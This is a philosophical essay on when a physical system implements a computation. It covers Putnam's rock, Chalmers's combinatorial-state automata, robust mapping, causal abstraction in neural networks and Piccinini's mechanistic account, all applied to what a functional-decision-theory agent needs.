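Putnam's rock falls short of implementing an automaton in two ways. Its transitions are unreliable, since slightly different weather might have pushed it into a condition that has no label. An automaton can also have rules that a given run never uses, such as a rule that C leads to D, and Putnam's method then leaves nothing in the rock to correspond to C. He has matched the rock only to a trace of the automaton, the sequence of states it goes through on one run.

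These gaps are easy to fill. Suppose the system contains a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Chalmers suggests that radioactive decay and marks on a rock might serve as the clock and the dial. Write $[i,j]$ for the system with its clock in state $i$ and its dial at $j$.

1. With the dial at 1, map $[1,1], [2,1], [3,1]$ and so on to the steps of the actual run.
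2. If C never comes up, map $[1,2]$ to C, $[2,2]$ to whatever follows C, and so on.
3. Use further dial settings until every state of the automaton has a place.

Given a clock that never runs out of states, all the strong conditionals now hold, even if nobody ever moves the dial. So every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs.

When the automaton takes inputs, a clock is not enough, because it goes through the same states whatever the system receives. But a system that records all its inputs is in a different state after each possible input history, so one can map each of these states to the state the automaton would have reached after that history. Chalmers shows that any system with such a record, a dial and the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. For example, the machine that always outputs 0 implements the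 prime-tester once it has a recorder and a dial. Chalmers calls this "quite counterintuitive" and attributes it to the formalism, which treats each state as a single item without parts. His own account therefore also requires the system's parts to match the computation's. Other philosophers restrict the mappings with causal or informational conditions.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. An FDT agent can't dismiss this claim as too narrow, because her equation also concerns her function at a single input. But she wants to know what would be different if the function had another output at that input, and for the rock, as for the economy, only the labels would be different. That is a good reason for her to reject the simple mapping account.

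### Accepting the liberal view

Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and denies that its consequences are alarming. He points out that the oxygen molecules in any region of air can be numbered in countless ways without troubling anyone, and that a government taking a census uses the enumeration it cares about. On his view, the rock's mappings are true but useless. A computer differs from a rock because people can give it an input of their choice and learn something they didn't know.

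He also argues that the demand for counterfactuals has no principled stopping point. A pocket calculator that accepts six digits can't add $10^6$ and $10^6$, yet we say it adds. Schweizer thinks our purposes determine how many unperformed sums a device must be able to do, and notes that Bishop later extended Putnam's method to any finite set of alternatives chosen in advance. The requirement is vague, but the calculator still differs from the rock. One short code covers hundreds of billions of sums on the calculator, whereas whoever maps the rock's states to sums must work out each answer herself.

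Schweizer's treatment of error makes his view a problem for FDT. He imagines a device that adds correctly on 50,000 test inputs but has a hidden fault that makes it get some larger sums wrong. He says there is no objective fact about whether the device is adding with errors or correctly computing some other function, so his view fails the requirement about error. In an earlier paper, *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, he goes further and argues that two distinct interpretations of a system are enough to rule out any fact about which computation it is "actually" performing.

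An example from Gottlob Frege suggests that that inference is too quick. A pile of playing cards numbers fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs, and both counts are correct. Curtis-Trudel builds a defence of unlimited pancomputationalism on this example. With odd enough units, such as thirds of cards, almost any number applies to the pile. Counting is still meaningful, because a question about number comes with a unit.

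In computation, the role of the unit is played by a "labelling scheme", which sorts physical states into types and assigns symbols to the types. Take a circuit that outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes AND if 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, and OR if the labels are swapped. Once someone fixes the scheme, we can find out what the circuit computes only by measuring it. Fixing the scheme also makes prediction possible again. Under unlimited pancomputationalism, a robot implements every path-finding algorithm, including those that would send it another way, but relative to one scheme it implements a particular algorithm and should take a particular route.

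Curtis-Trudel offers no general rule for choosing schemes, but thinks particular projects give us reasons to choose one over another. Engineers build circuits around two stable voltage levels, so it makes sense to group voltages that way. A scheme for the visual system would refer to neurons and their firing rates, which rocks don't have.

In a reply to Curtis-Trudel's post *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?*, Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini reject the comparison with counting. They argue that different counts of a pile correspond to real ways of dividing it into parts, whereas Putnam's labels capture nothing about the rock's structure or dynamics. In their book they liken unlimited pancomputationalism to the view that a block of marble already *is* every statue that someone could carve from it. They accept that one system can have several good computational descriptions,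 and Curtis-Trudel agrees that describing the rock as an automaton is unilluminating. The two sides still disagree about whether there is a general line between good and bad descriptions, or only better and worse descriptions for a given purpose.

An FDT agent needs a general standard for grouping physical states more than a neuroscientist does. Curtis-Trudel considers the possibility that the best schemes for computers group states by their electrical properties and the best schemes for brains group them partly by chemistry, so that neither kind of scheme applies to the other kind of system. He advises giving up on a standard that holds across contexts. But the agent in Newcomb's problem has to compare a brain with a computer. She could use a different scheme for each and check whether both yield her function, but if she may choose the second scheme freely, a rock would pass as easily as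 the predictor's simulation. She therefore needs a reason to prefer one scheme, and her only purpose in choosing is to find out which systems' outputs depend on hers.

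## Limited pancomputationalism and restrictions on mappings

The simple mapping account can count a system as computing even if one of its physical states follows another by accident. Most critics of the account keep the mapping but require a stronger link between the mapped states. The rock that seemed to implement a NOT gate as it warmed in the sun illustrates the effect of this requirement.

On a counterfactual account, the rock implements the computation only if it would go to T+1 whenever it was at temperature T, but in the evening it cools instead. On a causal account, the first state must cause the second, but the sun causes the rock to warm from T to T+1. On a dispositional account, the system in the first state must be disposed to move to the second, as sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, but a rock at T has no tendency of its own to get warmer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy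 concludes that the rock fails all three tests. A laptop also runs on outside energy, but its present state determines what it does with that energy, whereas the weather determines what the rock does next.

Requiring stronger links between states excludes the warming rock but not every rock. Chalmers showed that any system with a clock and a dial satisfies the counterfactual conditions for every automaton without inputs, and a rock with a wristwatch inside it would have both. Each state of a watch also causes the next and is disposed to lead to it, so a causal or dispositional account doesn't obviously help. Chalmers therefore added a requirement about the system's parts.

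### Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata

In place of an ordinary finite automaton, Chalmers uses a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose state is a list of components $[S_1,\dots,S_n]$. Its rules determine the new value of each component from the old values of all of them and from the inputs:

$$([I_1,\dots,I_k],[S_1,\dots,S_n]) \rightarrow ([S'_1,\dots,S'_n],[O_1,\dots,O_l])$$

A physical system implements the CSA if it meets two conditions:

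1. Its internal state divides into substates, each in a distinct physical region, and a mapping takes each substate to its own component of the CSA. Similar mappings cover inputs and outputs.
2. For every rule of the CSA, including rules that the actual run never uses, if the system were in a state and receiving inputs that map to the left side, this would cause it to enter a state and produce outputs that map to the right side.

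A two-bit counter, which cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11, shows how much this adds. As an ordinary automaton it is a cycle of four states, and any reliable clock implements it. As a CSA it has two components: the right-hand bit, which flips at every step, and the left-hand bit, which flips only when the right-hand bit is 1. An implementation now needs a separate region for each bit, and changing the right-hand region alone must change what the left-hand region does next. A watch inside a rock has no such pair of regions unless it contains a counter.

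The number of required transitions grows quickly with the number of components. A CSA with 300 binary components has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combined states, and a system that implements it must make the right transition from every one of them. This supports the reader of Bentham's Bulldog's blog who doubted that anything resembling a brain's algorithm occurs in the economy.

Sprevak (2012) argues in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that the account excludes Putnam's mappings only if it requires a CSA's components to be mapped to distinct physical regions. Without that requirement, a CSA is just an ordinary automaton in another notation, because its list of components can be coded as a single number. For example, using the components as powers of successive primes turns the list [1, 2] into $2^1 \times 3^2 = 18$. The coded automaton has the same states and transitions,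 and Putnam's method works on it.

Sprevak thinks the requirement excludes real computers whose components share a region or move between regions. Old machines stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury and told them apart by their delays, and a modern computer can move data around its memory without disturbing the computation. He also thinks the requirement admits too much. In any object, we can pick $n$ regions that touch one another. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any automaton, and if someone may label the border states freely as inputs and outputs, the regions together go through the transitions of any CSA.

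The second criticism is more serious, but the construction covers only what the regions actually do. Sprevak says that giving the transitions counterfactual force "is not hard", without showing how, and the criticism depends on this step. In the counter, changing one region has to affect its neighbour, but a region that only ran through the stages of its own clock would carry on the same way whatever happened to the regions next to it. The first criticism does show that "distinct region" is a poor definition of an independent part. Sprevak would define independence by what the parts represent, which would turn Chalmers's account into a semantic one.

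He also doubts that CSAs can stand in for every other kind of computation. Chalmers holds that one can rewrite a Turing machine, for example, as a CSA by treating the state of its head and the symbol on each square of its tape as components. The rewritten machine solves the same problems, but it no longer distinguishes the data on the tape from the head that controls the process, and it can get from square 1 to square 15,000 without passing over the squares in between. The translation makes no difference to an FDT agent who counts instances by function, since the outputs are the same, but it may erase differences that matter to one who counts by algorithm.

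### Why everything computes something

Chalmers and Matthias Scheutz, another defender of the causal account, reject unlimited pancomputationalism but accept limited pancomputationalism, the thesis that every physical system performs one or a few computations, fixed by objective facts about the system. A causal account makes the limited thesis hard to avoid. If to compute is to have a causal structure that matches a computation's formal structure, and everything has some causal structure, then everything computes, though the computation may be trivial. For example, a rock at a steady temperature plausibly implements the automaton that has one state and stays in it.

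On Scheutz's version, each system implements a few computations, some of which encode the others. For example, the counter's right-hand bit alternates between 0 and 1, so anything that implements the counter also implements the two-state automaton. This kind of multiplicity is harmless because the automaton's computation is part of the counter's.

Another argument for limited pancomputationalism starts from the semantic account, on which computing is the processing of representations. It adds the premises that a state represents whatever it carries information about and that every physical state carries information about something. A rock's temperature, for example, carries information about the sunshine because the temperature varies reliably with it. If both premises are true, every system processes representations and so computes. Both are controversial, and someone with a stricter view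 of representation can accept the semantic account without accepting the conclusion.

Some physicists give a third reason, that the universe itself is a computer. Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin proposed that it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to the states of their neighbours. Later writers such as Seth Lloyd prefer to describe it as a quantum computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little positive evidence for the idea. It also would not help an FDT agent much, since she could know that everything is part of one computation without knowing which parts share her function.

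Critics complain that limited pancomputationalism makes it uninformative to say that a system computes. Rocks, hurricanes and laptops would all compute in the same sense, although engineers work hard to build things that compute reliably. Defenders reply that *which* computation a system performs is what explains its behavior, and that rocks and laptops perform very different ones. This reply may not satisfy someone who wants a theory of what makes computers special, but it should satisfy an FDT agent, because a rock that performs some trivial computation is not an instance of her.

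### One system at many grains

Piccinini raises a more troublesome objection to limited pancomputationalism. Any moderately complex system, he points out, satisfies indefinitely many objective computational descriptions. Someone who models a galaxy as a cellular automaton can choose different cell sizes, time steps, and rules, or do the same calculations with a Turing machine. The limited pancomputationalist seems committed to saying that the galaxy performs all these computations at once, but laptops do not appear to compute in that sense.

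The objection is a little too quick to treat every good model as a candidate. A program can predict a galaxy well without having states that match the galaxy's, so a causal account need not say that the galaxy runs that program. But some matching descriptions will be coarser than others, and the limited pancomputationalist has to accept them all or find a privileged one.

One candidate for the privileged description is the most accurate description of the fundamental physical level. This would be a severe problem for FDT, because a brain and a computer have almost nothing in common when described particle by particle, so even a perfect simulation of the agent would perform a different computation from hers.

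Ma and Kanai (2026) offer a more promising candidate in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a paper about consciousness. They separate three choices an observer makes in describing a system. The choice of labels, such as "0" and "1", is arbitrary. Choosing the system's boundary, variables and possible interventions takes theoretical judgement, but the choice can turn out to be wrong, because it implies effects that the interventions may fail to produce. The third choice is the grain, and they argue that the system's responses to intervention determine the right one once the observer has made the other two choices.

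One way to find that grain is to use a measure called effective information. Roughly, it measures how much we learn about a system's next state by setting its present state at random. Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three it moves to one of those three at random, and from the fourth it stays where it is. Setting all four states equally often yields about 0.81 bits of information about the next state. If we group the first three states together, the system has two states, each of which always leads to itself, and the measure rises to 1 bit. The coarser description scores higher because the finer one distinguishes three states that all give the same probabilities for what comes next.

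Ma and Kanai admit that different measures of this sort can select different grains in the same system, so their proposal doesn't yet single out one description. Their distinction between labels and groupings is still useful because it can be tested by checking predictions about interventions on the system. A change of grouping can alter these predictions, but a change of notation, such as MacAskill's minus sign, never does.

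An FDT agent should probably prefer to accept all the descriptions. The predictor's laptop runs an operating system, a simulation program and, if the simulation works as intended, the agent's decision function. If the laptop *really* performed only one of these computations, it might well not be the decision function. The agent needs there to be a fact about whether her function is among the computations the laptop performs. The laptop can perform many others, provided that her function doesn't count merely because of free labelling.

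### The robust mapping account

Anderson and Piccinini think that causal accounts still let in too much. In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), they propose a "robust mapping account" with three conditions, which they derive from physical information theory:

1. For every value of every variable in the computation, some part of the system has physical states that map to that value.
2. If one physical state leads to another, the corresponding computational states must be linked by the corresponding transition.
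3. Each physical state that maps to a computational state must be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as that computational state is.

The first condition resembles Chalmers's requirement about parts, the second is common to all mapping accounts, and the third is new. In the rock, temperatures T and T+2 both map to 0. Someone who knows only that the gate is at 0 can tell that 1 comes next, but not how far the run has gone, whereas someone who knows that the rock is at T+2 can tell that this is the second 0. She learns more from the temperature than she would from the computational state, so the mapping isn't robust.

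The same reasoning seems to exclude the clock and dial. A mapping that groups the third and seventh ticks under one state discards a difference that anyone looking at the clock can see. In a working logic gate, by contrast, 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts both count as 1 and have the same consequences, so knowing the exact voltage doesn't help predict the output. Real gates probably satisfy the condition only approximately. If the voltage sagged as a battery ran down, a careful observer could use it to estimate how long the machine had been running.

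This condition identifies what was wrong with Putnam's labels better than the demand for counterfactuals did. The rock's temperatures contain all the information about where it is in the run, but the labels leave that information out and present the rock as carrying out a simpler process. The account also requires physical states that share a label to be alike in what follows from them. This explains why they should resemble each other, which Peter Godfrey-Smith had proposed as a separate restriction.

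Anderson and Piccinini also argue against limited pancomputationalism. The causal argument for it assumes that a computation mirrors a system's causal structure. Even in a circuit designed to compute, most of the microphysical causal structure has no counterpart in the computation, and we ignore it when we map voltages to 0 and 1. An ordinary object, which nobody designed to suppress such details, will match a computation even less well.

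This counts against the idea that each thing performs *the* computation that its causal structure constitutes. It counts less against the weaker claim that each thing implements some computation, since a description can leave out most of a system's causal structure and still be true of the rest. The rock at a steady temperature may even pass the robust mapping test for a one-state automaton. For FDT, the dispute about such cases matters much less than whether the account rules out rocks deliberating about Newcomb's problem, which it does.

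### The same problem in neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a testable form of Putnam's problem. They often want to know which algorithm a trained network uses, and unlike neuroscientists, they can inspect and alter every internal state. One of their main tools is causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one.

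A typical task presents two pairs of objects and asks whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ records whether the first two objects are the same, $B_2$ records whether the second two are the same, and the answer is "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. To test whether a network implements this algorithm, a researcher proceeds as follows:

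1. Run the network on one input, say a matched pair followed by a mismatched pair. The right answer is "no".
2. Run it on a second input whose last two objects match, and record the part of the internal state that supposedly encodes $B_2$.
3. Run the first input again, but substitute the recorded part for the original.
4. Check whether the network now answers "yes", as the algorithm would if someone had changed $B_2$ alone.

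The test requires much more than Putnam's mappings do, because it also covers what would happen if someone altered part of the system. But information in a neural network is usually spread over many neurons, so the researcher first needs an "alignment map" that re-describes the network's internal state in new coordinates. In the task with two pairs, no set of individual neurons corresponded to $B_1$ or $B_2$, but a simple rotation of the coordinates revealed both. The researcher must then decide which alignment maps to allow.

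Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, causal abstraction becomes trivial. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
2. No layer of the network loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would produce it.
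4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network. The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Since the internal state determines the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variables from that state and store the remaining information in the spare coordinates. If we then change the value of one variable, the inverse map gives an internal state from which the network produces the algorithm's new answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

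The theorem is about algorithms, not functions. The network and the algorithm must give the same output for every input, so the result, like Putnam's weaker theorem, matters little to an agent who counts instances by the function they compute.

The experiments are harder for her to dismiss, because they include networks that can't do the task. On the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues trained complicated alignment maps on a small untrained network with random connections, and it matched the algorithm in more than 80% of substitutions. They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence about two friends in which one gives something to the other, the models had to complete it with the recipient's name. Only the larger models ever learned to do this, but with a complicated enough map, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm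 perfectly.

In these cases the match evidently comes from the alignment map, much as the match in Putnam's argument comes from whoever assigns the labels. Two further results support this. The match broke down when the researchers tested the maps on names that had not appeared during training. When they allowed only linear maps, the match roughly tracked the model's actual ability and came close to perfect only once the largest model was fully trained. However, the match for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the most complicated maps they trained were too simple.

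*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps does not solve the problem. Its example is a hypothetical language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects in the normal way. Someone adds a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior does not change. A researcher then picks a coordinate halfway between the direction of this idle neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Copying the value of that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man also moves the model's state along the direction that controls the verb, and can change "is" to "are". By the usual test, the model appears to use a rule that makes verbs plural after female subjects, though it has no such rule. The researchers found similar spurious features in real models,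 in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

FDT faces a problem similar to that of the idle neuron. A system might record something about the agent without using it, and a clever description could combine that record with what the system actually does. The substitution test would then make the system appear to depend on her reasoning when it doesn't. To rule this out, she has to check whether the supposed parts of her function affect one another when nobody is intervening.

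### Accepting the result and asking for generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the triviality theorem and keep the permissive definition. On this definition, a system implements a computation if one can re-describe the system in new variables and then group those variables so that interventions on the system match interventions on the computation. They leave open which re-descriptions to allow.

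One of their examples shows how odd an implementation can be. A circuit computes $D_1$, which records whether the first two objects match, and $D_2$, which is already the final answer, and then copies $D_2$ to the output. No part of it compares only the last two objects. But comparing $D_1$ with $D_2$ always shows whether those objects match, so in new variables defined from $D_1$ and $D_2$, the circuit implements the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$. However, "changing $B_1$ alone" then becomes a complicated operation on the real circuit, which involves fixing $D_1$ and rewiring $D_2$ so that it depends only on the last two objects.

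Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this implementation because an engineer can use the description to control the circuit. But the description may lack explanatory value. A good computational description should help us predict what a system will do next, since we rarely want to understand just one system on a fixed list of inputs. For example, a child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with arrows once she can tell up from down. A mapping that relies on variables unrelated to how the system works gives us no reason to expect such generalization.

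They add that the contrived maps were strikingly hard to learn in Sutter's experiments. That is true of the maps for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the maps for the untrained language models worked perfectly on the names used to train the maps. These maps failed on new names, which is better evidence for the reply than any difficulty in learning them.

On this reply, as in Schweizer's and Curtis-Trudel's defences of unlimited pancomputationalism, there are a great many implementations, and the task is to find the useful ones. But this reply gives the FDT agent a more definite way to find them. She wants to know whether another system's outputs, which have matched her function so far, would go on matching it in a case that neither has yet faced. She could fix a mapping on some decisions and test it on others, as the engineer did with the unfamiliar calculating machine. A mapping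 for the economy, like one for the rock, would fail at the first new case.

The test isn't sufficient, because a mere correlation can also generalise. Neal's statistical predictor may continue to be right slightly more often than not without computing anything like the agent's function. A successful test also doesn't explain why the match holds. But it gives her evidence that doesn't depend on first deciding whether to take one box.

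Error remains a problem for every account in this family. Suppose a computer running a program for a function $f$ malfunctions and gives the wrong output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on a causal account, the process it went through counts as computing some other function $g$. A robust mapping alone does not solve this problem, because it covers what a system's states lead to and not what they should lead to.

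Anderson and Piccinini don't expect a mapping to solve this problem by itself. In a commentary on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Danielle Williams objected that their book offers robust mapping for artefacts and Piccinini's older mechanistic account for brains, as if the two were rival answers to one question. Anderson and Piccinini replied that the accounts are complementary. Robust mapping establishes whether a system bears the "physical signature" of a computation, whether or not performing that computation is the system's function. The mechanistic account adds what the system's function is, and therefore what counts as failing to perform it.

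## Piccinini's mechanistic account

Piccinini's mechanistic account provides a standard of correctness, which a mapping lacks. On this account, a calculator computes in much the way that a heart pumps blood. Its parts are organised to do the job it is for, so it can do that job badly.

In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) lists six requirements for an account of computation. There should be a fact about which computations a system performs, and those computations should help to explain its behaviour. The account should count calculators and laptops as computing systems, but not hurricanes or digestive systems. It should also allow for computations that go wrong, and distinguish more powerful computing devices from less powerful ones.

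Piccinini built the account mainly to determine whether a system computes. His 2015 book *Physical Computation*, as quoted in Shagrir's review, names separating computing mechanisms from other mechanisms as its main challenge. An FDT agent instead wants to know which systems compute the same function as she does. The account is relevant to that question, but much of the debate about it concerns locks and stomachs, which she already had little reason to think compute her function.

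### The definition, applied to an adder

In the 2015 version, a physical computing system is a mechanism whose teleological function is to perform a physical computation. A physical computation is such a mechanism's processing of medium-independent vehicles according to a rule.

One of Piccinini's own examples is a circuit that adds two binary numerals of four digits each. Given 0110 and 0111 (6 and 7), it should return 1101 (13). It works from right to left:

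1. 0 and 1 make 1.
2. 1 and 1 make 0, with 1 to carry.
3. 1, 1 and the carried 1 make 1, with 1 to carry.
4. 0, 0 and the carried 1 make 1.

A *mechanism* is a system that has its capacities because of what its components do and how they are organised. The adder's components are circuits, one for each column, made of logic gates. A gate takes one or two digits and returns one or two. An engineer can explain a gate by its transistors, but that explanation no longer involves computation, so Piccinini calls gates primitive computing components. The circuits must also be organised so that each column passes its carry only to the next column and the carry arrives in time.

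The *teleological function* of a thing is what it is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. Similarly, the adder warms the air around it, but its function is adding.

The mechanism works on *vehicles*. In the comments on his blog post *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini explains that a vehicle is a physical variable whose values can enter a system, change there and leave. In the adder, the vehicles are voltages on wires.

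A *rule* is a map from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs. The adder's rule pairs each of the 256 possible inputs with a sum. The adder must have the function of conforming to this rule, but the rule doesn't have to be written down inside the device.

Finally, a computation is *medium-independent* if its rule depends only on certain differences between vehicles. The adder's rule depends on the difference between high and low voltage but not on the colour of the wire, and an engineer could build an adder that follows the same rule with relays or water pipes. Piccinini's 2020 book contrasts such devices with a mousetrap, and Fuentes (2024) repeats the example in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*. One can make a mousetrap from springs, or from a laser detector and a falling cage, but it has to act on a mouse. Devices that raise one number to the power of another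 can differ both in how they work and in what physical states they work on.

### Digits

The adder is a digital device, and Piccinini's account of digits bears most directly on the problem of Putnam's rock. A digit is the physical counterpart of a letter in a finite alphabet. In the adder, all voltages close enough to one value count as one digit, those close enough to another value count as the other, and those in between count as neither. But someone could group the voltages in countless other ways, so Piccinini has to explain what privileges this grouping.

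Piccinini answers that the components determine which voltages count as the same digit. A memory cell settles only on states that count as digits. A gate responds in the same way to two slightly different high voltages, but differently enough to a high and a low voltage to produce the right outputs. A cell switching from one digit to the other passes through all the voltages in between, but the circuit's timing ensures that nothing else responds to the cell until it has settled. So the grouping reflects how the components affect one another. The groups that Putnam imposed on his rock had no such basis, since no part of the rock responded in the same way to its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes.

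The choice of symbols, by contrast, is arbitrary. If one engineer writes "1" for high voltage and another writes "0", their descriptions are what Piccinini calls "notational variants" of one description. This gives an FDT agent the single answer it was looking for, up to relabelling, as long as the components support only one grouping. Shagrir's examples of devices with two groupings challenge that assumption.

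Digital computation is sensitive to both the types of the digits and their order, so 0110 and 0011 are different inputs. Analog computation can use continuous variables as its vehicles, and its operations include integration. As Rescorla explains in his review of *Physical Computation*, a computing mechanism can normally tell two digits apart without ambiguity, but it can measure a continuous variable only to within some margin of error. In 2007 Piccinini's definition covered only strings of digits, and he thought that analog "computers" shared the name partly by historical accident, since they had once been called differential analyzers. He later widened the definition to computation in a generic sense, with digital and analog as two kinds.

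A device can contain continuous quantities and still be digital. The units of many artificial neural networks take continuous values, but if a network's inputs and outputs count only when they are close to certain standard values, Piccinini treats those standard values as digits.

### What fails, and where

| System | Part of the definition it fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary system | Teleological function | The planets are not for anything, and nothing enters as an input, passes through and leaves |
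| Rock | Teleological function | Its parts have no jobs. As a paperweight it would have one, but holding down paper is not processing vehicles |
| Stomach | Medium independence | Digestion depends on the particular chemistry of foods and enzymes |
| Generator of truly random digits | Rule | No rule fixes which digit comes next |
| Loom controlled by a program | Rule | It carries out the same operations whatever thread it receives |

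The stomach comes closest to qualifying as a computer, because it is a mechanism with a function, and it takes in inputs and turns them into outputs. Piccinini tries to construct a computational theory of digestion in which bites of food are digits and the order of eating makes them a string. But bites come in indefinitely many sizes and compositions, and chewing and mixing destroy their differences and order, which a computer must preserve long enough to respond to. He doesn't claim to have proved that stomachs don't compute. On his account, that is a question for scientists who study digestion, and so far they haven't needed digits to explain it.

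Piccinini is also content to leave the boundary of what counts as a logic gate vague. Many ordinary things take two inputs and produce an output that stands in some logical relation to them, so one could describe them as gates. Turning gates into a computer is much harder, because the outputs of one gate must be of the right type to serve as inputs to the next, and someone must connect, power and synchronise them all.

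### Miscomputation

Suppose the carry from the adder's second column arrives too late to affect the third. The third column then produces 0 instead of 1, and the adder returns 1001, or 9, as the sum of 6 and 7. Piccinini calls this miscomputation. A device miscomputes if it is computing a function $f$ on an input $i$ and produces an output other than $f(i)$.

The faulty process still fits some function $g$ that pairs 0110 and 0111 with 1001, so on a purely causal account the adder has computed $g$ correctly. A defender of the causal account could answer that the carry usually arrives in time, so the device has the causal structure of an adder and something disturbed it on this occasion. That answer works for a temporary fault but not for a wire that is always slow, because then the device's causal structure, including what it would do on other occasions, fits $g$ and not addition.

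On the mechanistic account, the circuit's function is to add, so returning 9 is a malfunction however often it happens. Schweizer's device with the hidden fault is likewise an adder that miscomputes, provided its function is to add. Miscomputing differs from misrepresenting, because a machine that sorts strings of letters can put them in the wrong order even if the letters stand for nothing.

Of the accounts covered so far, only Piccinini's meets the requirement about error. It lets an FDT agent say that a tired twin was running her decision function and made a mistake. But this answer depends entirely on the claim that there is a fact about what a thing is for.

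### Where functions come from

In 2007 Piccinini took no position on this and deferred to the biologists and engineers who assign functions in practice. He later developed a theory with Corey Maley. *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms* proposes that teleological functions are stable causal contributions to the objective goals of organisms, above all survival and inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. The theory covers artefacts as well as organs. An adder has the function of adding because such circuits, by adding, regularly help the people who design and use them achieve their goals.

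According to the best-known rival theory, hearts are for pumping because pumping led natural selection to preserve earlier hearts. If that were right, a perfect copy of a calculator or a brain that came together by chance would have no functions, so on the mechanistic account it would compute nothing.

Piccinini rejects this condition. In *Teleological Functions*, a post on The Brains Blog, he says his theory has the advantage of allowing a thing to have a function without a history of selection, since neuroscientists usually don't know that history and perhaps never could. In a reply to a reader of his post on representation, he says he grounds functions in current causal powers. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, a summary of later versions of the theory, also reports that they don't necessarily tie functions to selection. So an accidental origin does not by itself stop a duplicate from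 computing.

Some duplicates may not compute. Piccinini tells another reader that no outside mind has to interpret a computation, but that "organisms have to be there", because the processing must contribute to their goals. A calculator that formed by chance on an empty planet would not contribute to any organism's goals. It might still qualify under the 2020 definition, which Fuentes quotes. That definition assigns a function to the tokens of a type when tokens of that type make a regular contribution to a goal of organisms. If physical structure determines type, the calculator belongs to the same type as the useful ones on Earth and shares their function. But if type depends on who made the object, its function depends partly on its history.

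Piccinini also had to revise the theory to handle a problem that Elselijn Kingma pointed out. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because she has swallowed a poison that paralyses it. In both cases it contributes nothing to her goals, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini now adds that an organism with limited resources has to trade some functions off against others. Exercise diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles, so the pause in digestion is a trade-off rather than a malfunction. A malfunction occurs when a function needs performing, nothing performs it and no trade-off explains why.

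### Functions from a point of view

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst doubts that the mechanistic account should depend on a theory this new. He also suspects that it is circular. We have to know how a mechanism works to find out what it contributes to an organism's survival, but on Piccinini's account we can identify its working parts only once we know its function. We can start with a rough idea of what a heart does and refine it. This is harder with computation, because the surface of a brain gives little hint of which computations it performs, if any.

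This is a difficulty for scientists, but it doesn't show that the theory is circular. What makes something a function is a separate question from how we discover functions, and a fact can be hard to discover from either starting point without depending on itself.

Dewhurst's alternative follows Carl Craver in holding that we assign functions from an explanatory perspective, so things don't have functions in themselves. The heart is a pump if we want to explain circulation, and something like a metronome if we want to explain a rhythm that depends on its beat. In 2007 Piccinini accepted that we choose which phenomenon to explain, but he thought this harmless because a heart makes the same noises whether or not a doctor is listening. Dewhurst goes further and holds that the perspective also determines the function. On his account, something is a processor if we can pick out physical states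 that it reliably distinguishes and transforms, and those states are its digits.

One objection to this view is that it makes everything compute. Dewhurst largely accepts a limited version of this, that any given system probably performs some computation from some perspective. But he denies that each system performs every computation, because once we adopt a perspective, the system's physical structure limits which computations we can find. For example, if a chip responds to 2.5 volts exactly as it does to 0 volts, but differently to 5 volts, we may group 2.5 volts with 0 but not with 5. Similarly, nothing in a wall reliably sorts and transforms the states we would need for a word processor.

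All this depends on a standard for when two physical states are similar enough to count as the same digit, and Dewhurst leaves that standard open. One option is to require that the similarity have a common cause, such as a designer, which would make the account depend on the system's history again. Another is to prefer mappings that give a shorter description of what the system does. This ranks the rock's labels very low but provides no cut-off.

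The larger problem for an FDT agent concerns error. If a device's function depends on a perspective, so does the difference between an adder that makes mistakes and a device that correctly computes something else. Two observers with different interests could disagree about whether the agent's twin made a mistake, and neither would be wrong. The agent could use her own perspective, but she would need a reason for choosing it that didn't already assume what she ought to do.

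### Abstract descriptions of mechanisms

Other critics accept the functions but question whether the account is mechanistic. According to Fuentes's summary, Haimovici posed a dilemma for Piccinini in 2013. A mechanistic explanation is supposed to describe a system's actual parts, but a computational description leaves out nearly everything about them, since the same computation can run on silicon or on neurons. So either the description lacks physical details and is only an incomplete sketch, or it includes them and no longer applies to systems built differently.

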